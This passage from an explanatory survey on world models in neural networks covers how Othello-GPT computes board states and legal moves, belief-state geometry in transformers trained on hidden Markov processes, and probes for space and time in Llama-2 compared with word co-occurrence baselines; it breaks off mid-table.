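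Li and colleagues proposed some intermediate steps, such as looking for a board in language models whose training text happens to include game records. Another is to have a program simulate a small world and describe it in ordinary sentences, so that the true state is known for every sentence. Without such a simulation, researchers applying these methods to text have to decide beforehand which facts to probe for. The rules of chess define every piece and square, but Davis and colleagues point out that natural language has a vast range of plausible concepts.

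## Othello: how the board state is computed

The edits to Othello-GPT's activations showed that the network predicts moves from an internal board, but not how it computes that board from the list of moves. It might use one general procedure, such as replaying the game and flipping the trapped discs after each move, or it might combine many local rules that are each reliable only in some positions. Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to find out by tracing individual computations inside the network trained on random games. Their best guess was that it uses many local rules, or a "bag of heuristics", but they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

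Much of their evidence concerns single neurons, the units of the feed-forward network in each layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum is high enough. Researchers number Othello-GPT's eight layers from 0 to 7, so layer 1 is the second layer.

### Which squares are occupied

Working out which squares are empty needs no heuristics. An occupied square stays occupied for the rest of the game, so a square is empty only if its token has not yet appeared. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a technical note from the project, traces this computation. For each of the 60 playable squares, layer 0 appears to have exactly one neuron that fires when a player has just moved there. Earlier moves reach the current position through attention, which has eight parallel units called heads. One head in layer 0 brings in the previous move and another the move before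 that. Other heads cover all the earlier moves of one player or the other, and the note conjectures that they do the same for the rest of the game.

Measurements by Nanda and colleagues fit this account. Their probe told empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the attention step in layer 0 and 98.9% immediately after it. The network therefore has a short, nearly exact procedure for computing which squares are occupied, and it works the same way for every square. The colours are harder to compute because they depend on the order of the moves and on every earlier flip.

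### A rule about the squares below A4

A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, begins with an example from one game. After the sixth move, the layer 0 activations did not show whether the disc on C4 belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, but the layer 1 activations correctly indicated the opponent. Much of this change came from a single neuron in layer 1 that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied.

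The rows have letters, so these three squares lie directly below A4, on the top edge. The "opponent" here is the player who has just moved to A4, and any discs trapped down the column now have that player's colour. D4 needs no check because the four central squares are occupied from the start. But a move to A4 can also be legal because it traps discs along the top row or a diagonal, and then the column may not change.

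The network checks B4 in the following way:

1. The token A4 and the layer-0 neuron that detects it both push the rule's neuron towards firing.
2. If B4 appeared earlier in the game, three attention heads in layer 0 bring in a signal that keeps a second layer-0 neuron quiet.
3. If B4 has not appeared, the second neuron fires and blocks the rule's neuron.
4. When the rule's neuron does fire, it adds to the activations in the directions that a linear probe reads as "opponent's" for B4, C4 and D4.

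The note tests the rule on 50 games. In 37 of them, B4 and C4 both belonged to the opponent after the move to A4, as the rule predicts. In 6 games, B4 or C4 was empty, and the neuron did not fire. In the other 7, the neuron fired even though at least one of the two occupied squares belonged to the player about to move. The diagram shows the column just after the move to A4 in an example of each case.

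```
        Rule correct    Neuron silent    Rule misfires
  A4         O                O                O
  B4         O                .                M
  C4         O                M                M
  D4         O                M                M
  E4         M                O                M
  F4         .                .                .
```

  O = opponent's disc   M = disc of the player about to move
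  . = empty

  B4 and C4 inside the network during one misfire:
  layer 2: O   ->   layer 3: undecided   ->   layer 4: M
```

On the left, the discs on A4 and D4 have trapped those on B4 and C4. On the right, there is no opposing disc at the lower end of the column, so no discs in the column flip, and A4 must be legal because it flips discs in another line. The neuron still pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards the wrong colour, and later layers have to outweigh it. In the game at the bottom of the diagram, a probe read both B4 and C4 as the opponent's in layer 2. In layer 3 it gave neither colour a probability above 80%, and in layer 4 it read both squares correctly. The readings were right by layer 4 in all seven games.

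Lin and colleagues saw similar reversals across the board. In layers 0 to 4, the encoded state of a square often shifts back and forth before it settles, as expected if the network adds up many rules that are usually right. However, the rule in the worked example accounts for only 20–25% of the change at C4 that led to its discovery. The note's explanation for the rest, that many similar rules produce it, is a hypothesis.

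### From the board to the legal moves

The evidence for local rules is much broader in the second half of the computation, where the network derives the legal moves from the board. Each combination of square, direction and length of trapped line that makes a move legal is a separate pattern. A square has 15 to 18 such patterns, and the whole board has 1,036.

Lin and colleagues treated each neuron as a yes-or-no detector for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of a neuron's firings that are correct with the share of the patterns' appearances on which it fires. A perfect detector scores 1. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

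Lin and colleagues switched these neurons off to test whether they affect the predictions. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the move associated with each neuron by an average of 1.5% and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, perhaps because several neurons usually promote the same move.

In layer 7, the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move by an average of 15%, so these neurons normally lower the probability of the moves whose patterns they detect. Lin and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on random games, where the best prediction gives all legal moves the same probability. The middle layers could boost a move that is legal along three lines more than a move that is legal along one, and the last layer would then have to even out their probabilities.

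The network also contains cruder heuristics. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corners and edges are never legal in the first few moves but often are later. Every legal move is next to an occupied square, but so are many illegal moves. In the intermediate layers, these illegal moves tend to score higher than other illegal moves.

### Legal moves before a complete board

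If the network always worked out the board first and derived the moves from it, the board would be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer in which their probes classified all 64 squares correctly. For the moves, they applied the network's final scoring step to each layer's activations and found the first layer in which the top-scoring moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and they did so more often as the game went on.

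The network does not need a complete board, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with two looser standards. One required only 90% of the squares to be correct, and the other only the squares that make the legal moves legal. The trend was the same. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network may need only simple facts, such as whether a square is empty and what surrounds it. *Othello GPT 1* (2025), a study of a smaller network trained on a six-by-six board, notes that when one empty square remains, a network can predict the last move from the list of earlier moves without computing the colour of any disc.

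Nanda and colleagues propose that the network has multiple circuits, or separate mechanisms, for predicting legal moves. One uses its computed board state, while simpler ones suffice late in the game. The network still makes some use of the board state at that stage, since editing it changes the predictions. Nanda and colleagues also suggest that early layers may make a rough prediction with simple rules, which later layers refine using the board state.

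Their probes also read the board less accurately near the end of the game. Either the network doesn't compute the full board when its predictions no longer depend on it, or it has trouble computing the board and uses shortcuts instead. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability assigned to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This fits the idea that late predictions rest on less reliable rules, but it doesn't show whether the shortcuts or the less accurate board came first.

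*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) provides some support for the first explanation. It describes a model that was trained to predict moves in a million Othello games, then trained further to output the board. The model often recovered only "enough of" the board to calculate the legal next moves. Training on next-token prediction does little to make a network distinguish two boards at a point where they allow the same moves.

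### What a transformer can do in eight layers

Readers of Lin and colleagues' report replied that a transformer may have no better option. A conventional program would store the board and update it after each move. Suppose Othello-GPT finishes computing the board for move 20 in layer 5. Starting from that board would help it compute the board for move 21, but layers 0 to 5 cannot read it, because attention in each layer can use only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions. Layer 6 could read the old board, but the new one should also be complete by then.

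Updating the board one move at a time would therefore take about one layer per move. Nanda and colleagues say a full game would need 60 layers. *Othello GPT 1* gives a figure of 31 for the six-by-six board, although that network needed only about five layers to compute the board. The network must be working on many moves in parallel, using still-incomplete information about earlier boards. The readers take "incomplete" to mean something like "probably true, according to a heuristic". Using some rules to make a first guess and others to correct it may be close to the best this architecture allows.

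The same constraint could explain why the rules are tied to particular squares. The network has to evaluate the whole board in one pass, so even a general rule about trapped discs would need a separate copy for every place it might apply. One reader compared this to a circuit that adds numbers in a fixed number of steps. Each part performs a simple logical operation, and no part looks like an algorithm for addition on its own. On this view, if a short description could generate the whole list of rules, the bag of heuristics would be a general algorithm carried out in parallel.

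The rule about A4 is some evidence against that, because Lin and colleagues report that it does not generalise to shifted positions on the board. But one rule isn't conclusive, and nobody has yet written down the complete list of rules. The reply is also consistent with their main finding that the network relies on local rules, and would explain why it does.

### Searching for rules automatically

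Local rules may not account for the whole computation. Jim Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* precisely defines rules for flipping discs. Each rule applies when a given number of one player's discs lie in a given direction before a disc of the other player. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), Maar also identified circuits that carry colour changes from move to move across the whole board, which a list of local rules would leave out.

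Singh and colleagues extended the work of Lin and colleagues from hand-picked examples to every neuron. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, which asks up to four yes-or-no questions to predict how strongly the neuron fires. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The rest may take part in more distributed computations, but some may follow rules that need more than four questions.

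They then replaced the well-explained neurons' activations with their trees' predictions, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activity, accuracy dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

A finer experiment tested whether the neurons respond to particular patterns. For each playable square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons whose trees respond to the first. They compared positions containing only the first pattern with positions containing only the second, which served as a control. The results were clearest for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four area:

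| Effect on the probability of the move | First pattern present | Control pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern than for the control. But in about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, so the network must have other ways of predicting it. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network uses both rule-like neurons and more distributed computation.

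The researchers also checked whether the network stores a second copy of the board. A linear probe on layer 5 classified squares with 99.4% accuracy. After they removed the directions this probe used from the activations, a newly trained probe was right only 33% of the time, which is chance for three options. Layer 5 therefore seems to contain just one linear representation of the board, which many rules help compute and many others use.

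The network can therefore use a board state and still compute it with a bag of heuristics. The edits test whether the network uses a board, while the work on neurons examines how it computes the board and the moves. A rule about A4 that is sometimes wrong does not undermine the edits, because later layers correct the board before the network makes its prediction. However, Lin and colleagues suspect that the network's rare illegal predictions occur in unusual positions that the learned rules handle badly. Researchers could check this by collecting those errors and tracing the rules behind them.

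## Hidden Markov processes: what good prediction requires a model to track

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, so an ideal predictor never has to guess the state. Readers of most text are less certain. Halfway through a detective story, for example, they don't know who the murderer is, and a model predicting the next word has to allow for several suspects. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of physics, specifies what an ideal predictor must track in such cases. It makes precise the claim that a world model would improve prediction, and researchers have since compared small transformers with its predictions.

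### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process has a set of states that an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Shalizi and Shalizi (2014), in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, use a small example called the Even Process:

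- In state 1, it is equally likely to emit A and stay in state 1, or to emit B and move to state 2.
- In state 2, it always emits B and returns to state 1.

The number of Bs between any two As is therefore always even.

An ideal observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can still give each state a probability. These probabilities make up the observer's belief state. To update it, let $T^{(x)}$ be a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits the token $x$ and moves to state $j$. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of numbers, the belief after seeing $x$ is

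$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the long run the Even Process spends two thirds of its time in state 1, so an observer who has seen nothing starts with the belief (2/3, 1/3). Suppose the first token is B. Then

$$\eta\, T^{(B)} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{2}{3} & \tfrac{1}{3} \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{3} & \tfrac{1}{3} \end{pmatrix}$$

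The entries sum to 2/3, the probability the observer had given to a B. Dividing each entry by 2/3 gives the new belief, (1/2, 1/2). The table continues the example.

| Tokens so far | Probability of state 1 | Probability of state 2 | Probability that the next token is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| BB | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| BBA | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| BBAB | 0 | 1 | 0 |

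After the first A, the observer knows the state and can always keep track of it by remembering whether the number of Bs since the last A is odd or even, as in the lamp example. Unlike the observer, who already knows the rules, a network has to learn them from the output of the process during training. It then has to work out the current state from each new sequence.

### When two histories are equivalent

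Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define the states a predictor needs without referring to hidden states. Two histories are equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after both. In the Even Process, "A" and "ABB" are equivalent, while "AB" is in a different class because only a B can follow it. All histories that contain an A fall into two classes, which correspond to the two hidden states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem uses the same idea for languages in which a string is either allowed or forbidden.

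Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that a predictor must keep these classes apart to predict futures of every length as well as possible. If it merged two classes, it would average their different forecasts, which on average leaves more uncertainty about the future than using the right forecast for each history. But it doesn't have to merge equivalent histories. A predictor that stores "A" and "ABB" as separate cases, with the same forecast for each, predicts just as well. The classes are the unique best solution only if the predictor must also use as little memory as possible. Any pressure on a network to represent equivalent histories alike must therefore come from something other than accuracy, such as limited capacity.

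Predicting only the next token requires a model to track less than predicting later tokens too. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. After the history "01", the next token is the random bit. After "10", the last 0 might be either the random bit or the fixed 0, so the next token is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if the next token is 0, the one after it must be 0 when the original history was "01" and 1 when it was "10". A network that had discarded the difference between the two histories could not predict that later token.

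This argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from one token to the next and cannot access earlier tokens directly. Shalizi and Shalizi show that, in general, if a summary contains everything needed to predict the next token and can be updated from itself and the new token alone, it contains everything needed to predict the whole future. A transformer can access earlier positions through attention, so it might recover the difference between "01" and "10" only when a prediction depends on it. Shai and colleagues therefore test the hypothesis that transformers represent the full belief state.

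### A fractal in the activations

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then emits the new state's token 85% of the time and each of the other two tokens 7.5% of the time. An observer can never be certain of the state. Seeing one A raises the probability of A's state from 33% to 85%, and seeing a second A raises it to about 97%.

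Each belief consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Seeing an A moves every point towards one corner, seeing a B moves it towards another, and seeing a C moves it towards the third. Applying these moves repeatedly in every possible order produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. This is a demanding prediction because such a pattern is unlikely to appear in a network's activations by chance.

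Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from this process. They ran it on every possible input of up to ten tokens and fitted a linear regression to predict the correct belief from the 64 activations at the end of the last layer. The fractal appeared in the regression's predictions. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical error was around two percentage points.

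The researchers also checked that the regression had not created the pattern. When they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the error was similar. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal but broke its connection to the histories, the regression placed every input near the centre of the triangle. The pattern emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the prediction loss fell.

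These controls don't rule out the simple explanation that the network represents only its next-token prediction. In this process, the next-token probabilities are enough to calculate the belief, so such a network could contain much the same pattern. A second process separates the belief from the prediction. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities.

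Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of these beliefs. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, compared with 31% for distances between the next-token probabilities. The network therefore distinguished between histories more finely than its next prediction required. Unexpectedly, no single layer contained the beliefs in linear form, and the regression found them only when it used the activations of all the layers together. By the last layer, the network no longer needs distinctions that don't affect the next token.

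This task doesn't require a linear representation, since another researcher had hand-built a transformer that solves it perfectly without one. Shai and colleagues did not edit the activations, and they say they did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) adds some causal evidence from open-source language models that had not been trained on these processes but read their output in a prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states, and intervening on those states changed the models' predictions. But the next-token probabilities are a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief state, so the interventions may have worked by changing only the part of the belief state that determines the next-token probabilities.

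### How attention approximates the update

The exact update handles one token at a time, computing each new belief from the previous one. A transformer with few layers cannot do this for a long sequence, for the same reason that Othello-GPT cannot replay a game move by move. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues traced what a one-layer transformer does instead on three-state processes.

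Attention treats each earlier token as separate evidence about the current state and adds up the corrections. If $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$, the result is

$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big]$$

Each token contributes a vector pointing to one corner of the triangle. Tokens further back contribute less, because the process may have changed state since. If the probability of moving to each other state is $x$, a token $n$ steps back has a weight proportional to $(1-3x)^n$. For $x = 0.15$, the weight falls by 45% with every step. Piotrowski and colleagues derived this pattern from the process and then found it in the trained network.

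The sum is only an approximation, because each token adds the same correction regardless of the other tokens. In the exact update, a second A in a row changes the belief much less than the first. After the attention step, the activations therefore form a fractal with a different shape, which the feed-forward network warps into nearly the correct one. How the feed-forward network does this is less clear. The formula for the attention step fits best when each state emits its own token between 20% and 60% of the time, a range that excludes the process Shai and colleagues used.

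The theory also correctly predicted that a single attention head would fall short when $x$ is above one third. The process is then less likely to stay in its state than to move to any given other state, so an A is evidence against A's state one step later and for it two steps later. The weights should therefore alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights cannot be negative. A network with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, while a network with two heads solved the problem by giving the heads opposite vectors.

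This looks much more like one general procedure than Othello-GPT's rules for particular squares do. The process is also far simpler than Othello, with three interchangeable states and no long chains of consequences.

### Features that do not help with the next token

Two studies from 2026 examine why networks keep information they don't need for their next prediction. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a walker that moves left, right, up or down on a grid and must reach a given endpoint after exactly 20 steps. The network receives up to eight of the walker's moves. The walker's position and the time determine the probabilities of all future moves, but predicting only the next move takes less information. In one version of the task, obstacles leave the walker able to go only up or down at three different positions, with the same probabilities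 at each. Only one of the three is the endpoint, so the probabilities of longer sequences of moves differ between them.

The transformers distinguished the three positions. After the attention step, the activations closely followed three numbers: the horizontal and vertical distances from the start, each divided by the number of steps, and the logarithm of the number of steps. A probe could find these numbers even in a network that used something else, because a position is just the sum of the moves. The study therefore also regressed the activations on the three numbers, which explained 86–99% of the variation.

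Attention averages over all earlier moves with nearly equal weights, and opposite moves have opposite vectors, so the average gives the position and discards the order of the moves. The same representation appeared in networks trained with one endpoint, two endpoints or obstacles. The similarity between the representations in the well-trained networks was 0.95–0.97, where 1 means identical up to rotation and size. This similarity dropped sharply after the feed-forward network, which turns the shared representation into predictions for a particular task.

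Recurrent networks reached the same loss, and probes could find the position in them too, but it was mixed with other information instead of forming a separate stage. Optimal prediction can thus require a recurrent network to track certain information without fixing how the network arranges it. The study suggests that transformers keep the extra detail about position partly because attention needs so little computation to produce it.

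Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, look for the cause in training. They divide the signal that adjusts the weights into three parts, according to how it can produce a feature at a given position:

- In direct learning, the feature improves the prediction of the very next token.
- In pre-caching, the feature improves later predictions, because later positions can retrieve it through attention.
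- In circuit sharing, the feature is useful at other positions, and since the same weights work at every position, the network computes it here too.

Rofin and colleagues applied this to Othello by separating the squares that affect the next legal moves from those that don't. Linear probes were more accurate on the first group, and the gap grew in deeper layers. They then retrained the network and measured how much each part of the signal moved the network's encoding of the squares towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and a positive number means the signal helped.

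| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Direct learning had no clear effect on squares irrelevant to the next move, but the other two parts had one. This explains why the network represents the whole board but is less reliable about squares that don't currently matter.

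Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories with the pre-caching signal blocked. This raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about as well as they did on models trained with the signal. So the signal improves prediction a great deal, but models can learn simple syntax without it.

### When statistics amount to a model

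Predictive equivalence is defined using only the probabilities of token sequences, yet for the Even Process it recovers the hidden states. A network that captured all the statistics of the sequence, at every length, would have to distinguish those states, so saying that a network has learned statistics doesn't rule out that it has learned a model of the source. The sceptical claim therefore has to be specifically about surface statistics.

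Even perfect statistics wouldn't reveal everything about the source. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov processes can generate the same sequences, so a predictor cannot tell them apart. Researchers call the equivalence classes of histories "causal states", but Shalizi and Shalizi say it is unclear whether they are causes in any strong sense.

Real networks also have limited data. According to Shalizi and Shalizi, a sequence of $N$ tokens gives reliable counts only for strings up to a length of about $\log_2 N / h$, where $h$ is the average uncertainty per token in bits. For the Even Process, $h$ is 2/3, so a million tokens give reliable counts for strings of up to about 30 tokens. That is long enough, because a few tokens usually identify the state. Their algorithm recovered both states from samples. A state cannot be recovered this way if identifying it takes longer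 strings than the data can support.

A network's capacity also limits what it can track. The kind of belief representation Shai and colleagues found takes about as many dimensions as there are hidden states, which is impossible for a realistic board game or for language, so a network has to compress. Othello-GPT does this by encoding each square separately instead of giving every possible board its own dimension. A network can also merge beliefs that are close together. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that nearby beliefs give similar predictions, so merging them need not make predictions much worse.

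The most serious problem for the argument is that no real network reaches the lowest possible loss, and a network can get very close to it without tracking the state. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves that for any hidden Markov process with $n$ states, the best predictor that sees only the last $\log_2 n / \epsilon$ tokens comes within $\epsilon$ bits of the optimal average loss. For 1,024 states and an error of 0.1 bits, that means 100 tokens. This is because every bad prediction is followed by a token that reveals something about the state, and there are only $\log_2 n$ bits to reveal.

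The data needed to learn such a predictor by counting grows exponentially with the number of tokens it uses, so a network trained on less data needs another method. Sharan and colleagues also show, assuming a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems, that for some processes no efficient method can learn the predictor from much less data. In those cases a network would not find the hidden states either.

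The Even Process shows how little a world model can improve average prediction. A predictor that sees only the last 20 tokens knows the state unless all 20 are Bs, which happens at one position in 1,024. At those positions its loss is about a quarter of a bit above the optimum, which averages to only 0.00025 bits per token over all positions. Sharan and colleagues conclude that average error is a poor measure where long-range structure matters, and suggest scoring predictors at selected positions instead. For the Even Process, those would be the positions that follow long runs of Bs.

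## Places and dates in Llama-2: maps or word associations

In Othello and in hidden Markov processes, researchers know the true state at every step. Ordinary text describes a world with no complete list of states, but some facts are easy to check, such as where a city is or when a person died. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for such facts inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and used linear probes to recover a recognisable map of the world. Critics have since recovered a blurred version of the same map from simple word co-occurrence statistics, so it is unclear what the first result showed.

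### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six datasets of names with known coordinates or dates. They trained linear probes to predict these from the activations at each name's last token, then tested the probes on held-out names.

They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which compares the squared errors of the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ with those of always guessing the average $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

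Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The table gives the results for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, at a layer 60% of the way through each network.

| Dataset | Names | Target | $R^2$, 7B | $R^2$, 13B | $R^2$, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | coordinates | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | coordinates | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
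| Places in New York City | 19,838 | coordinates | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Probe accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better on every dataset. Pythia, an older family of smaller models, did much worse, probably because it was trained on about a seventh as much text. Nonlinear probes were hardly more accurate than linear ones.

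Putting "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a place name made almost no difference to accuracy, so the model seems to compute the location even when it isn't asked to. Ten random tokens before the name reduced accuracy considerably, and writing the name in capitals reduced it somewhat. For headlines, reading the activations at a full stop added to the end worked better than reading them at the last word.

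Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the probe itself might be creating the map. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country but no information about where countries are. A linear probe can learn to multiply each feature by its country's coordinates and add up the results. The probe would then place every location at the centre of its country.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out, then used them to locate places in that country. For each place, the error was the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For the 70B model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right position relative to the others, but not at its true coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this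 weak evidence that the model has learned some geography. They note that it might instead have a hierarchy of regional features that cross national borders.

The probes did better when their training data left out a type of place instead of a country. The error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, which suggests that the model encodes the locations of cities and natural landmarks in much the same way. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century barely changed the error.

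### Neurons that respond to places and dates

A probe can extract information that the network does not use, so Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found individual neurons whose activity tracked the location of a place, or the date of a work or a person. Nobody had trained these neurons to report coordinates, so the probe cannot have created this pattern.

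They then intervened on one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They prompted the model with the title and creator of a famous work followed by "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade, and fixed the neuron's activity at various values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried: a song, a film and a book.

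Another test switched off single neurons by setting them to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles. Switching off one space neuron hurt predictions most for words such as "Europe" in a sentence that called Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. For another space neuron, the worst-affected tokens were mostly codes for types of climate. Switching off the time neurons mainly affected predictions in the titles of songs and albums, an effect that is harder to connect with dates.

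These tests go beyond decoding, and the decade experiment is the strongest because the output changed in the expected way. But it covered only one neuron and three works. The results for the space neurons would also fit a model that stores each place's region but no finer map.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited locations more directly in GPT-Neo, a smaller language model. They prompted it with a city's name followed by "is located in the country of". Partway through the network, they adjusted the activations so that a probe read the city's location either more or less accurately. Adjustments that made the reading more accurate raised the share of correct answers by only 0.18 percentage points, while those that made it less accurate reduced the share to nearly zero.

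Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was tiny because the model already had about as much geographic information as it could use. The collapse is hard to interpret because a large enough change to the activations could ruin the answer even if the model never used the location. They made 80 successive adjustments, each pushing the probe's reading further from the truth, and for this test they don't report trying a random change of the same size for comparison.

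Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They did not claim to have found a complete one, because a map of fixed locations does not describe how anything changes. They conjectured that the map is part of a fuller causal model that the network uses for prediction.

### Geography from newspapers

Researchers extracted rough maps from text long before large language models existed. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, started from the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together." They studied 50 large US cities using samples of three to five million words from each of three American newspapers.

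Two neighbouring cities may never appear in the same paragraph of such a small sample, so Louwerse and Zwaan used latent semantic analysis. This method counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word. Cities that appear with similar words get similar numbers, even if they never appear together. Louwerse and Zwaan then placed the cities on a plane so that those with more similar numbers were closer together.

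One axis of the resulting map correlated with longitude, at 0.61 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.29 for the New York Times and 0.32 for the Los Angeles Times. The other correlated with latitude, at 0.32, 0.40 and 0.44 respectively. A simpler method that counted only direct co-occurrences gave similar results. These correlations are modest, but the method built the map without the true coordinates, whereas a probe learns from thousands of them. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) notes that such a map does not show which end is north or which side is east, because its mirror image fits the similarities equally well.

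Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared early language models with Word2Vec, which produces static word embeddings. A static embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, computed from the words it occurs with, that stays the same in every context. The researchers trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities and compared their error with that of probes trained on shuffled coordinates. With linear probes, the error was 50% lower for Word2Vec, 56% lower for a large version of the language model BERT, and 36% lower for GPT-2. With nonlinear probes, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, at 67%.

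Average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, so the predictions could identify the continent but not much more. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models encoded limited geographic information and that the larger ones encoded more. Word2Vec had one advantage over BERT in the comparison, because it was trained on a collection of news text far larger than BERT's books and encyclopedia articles. Gurnee and Tegmark thought the results were probably weak because the models were small, the largest having 345 million weights. However, they did not try static embeddings on their own datasets.

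### Fixed vectors in place of Llama-2

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran that missing comparison on the places and historical figures. The baseline represents a name by the average of the static vectors for its words, so it has no layers or attention and ignores word order. A linear probe on these averages still reached an $R^2$ of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for the year of death across three sets of static vectors.

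To see where this information comes from, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were more similar to those of place names further east, west, north or south. Words in British spelling, such as "learnt" and "centred", were closer to eastern places, the names of American universities were closer to western ones, and "dengue" was closer to southern ones. A probe can combine such associations to estimate a place's coordinates, even though no single word gives them.

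Averaging gives two places with the same name the same vector, and the words in a name may carry little information about the place. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector depends on the words around links to the article and on the other articles it is connected to. The table compares the methods on the places and people that have these vectors.

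| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error for places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
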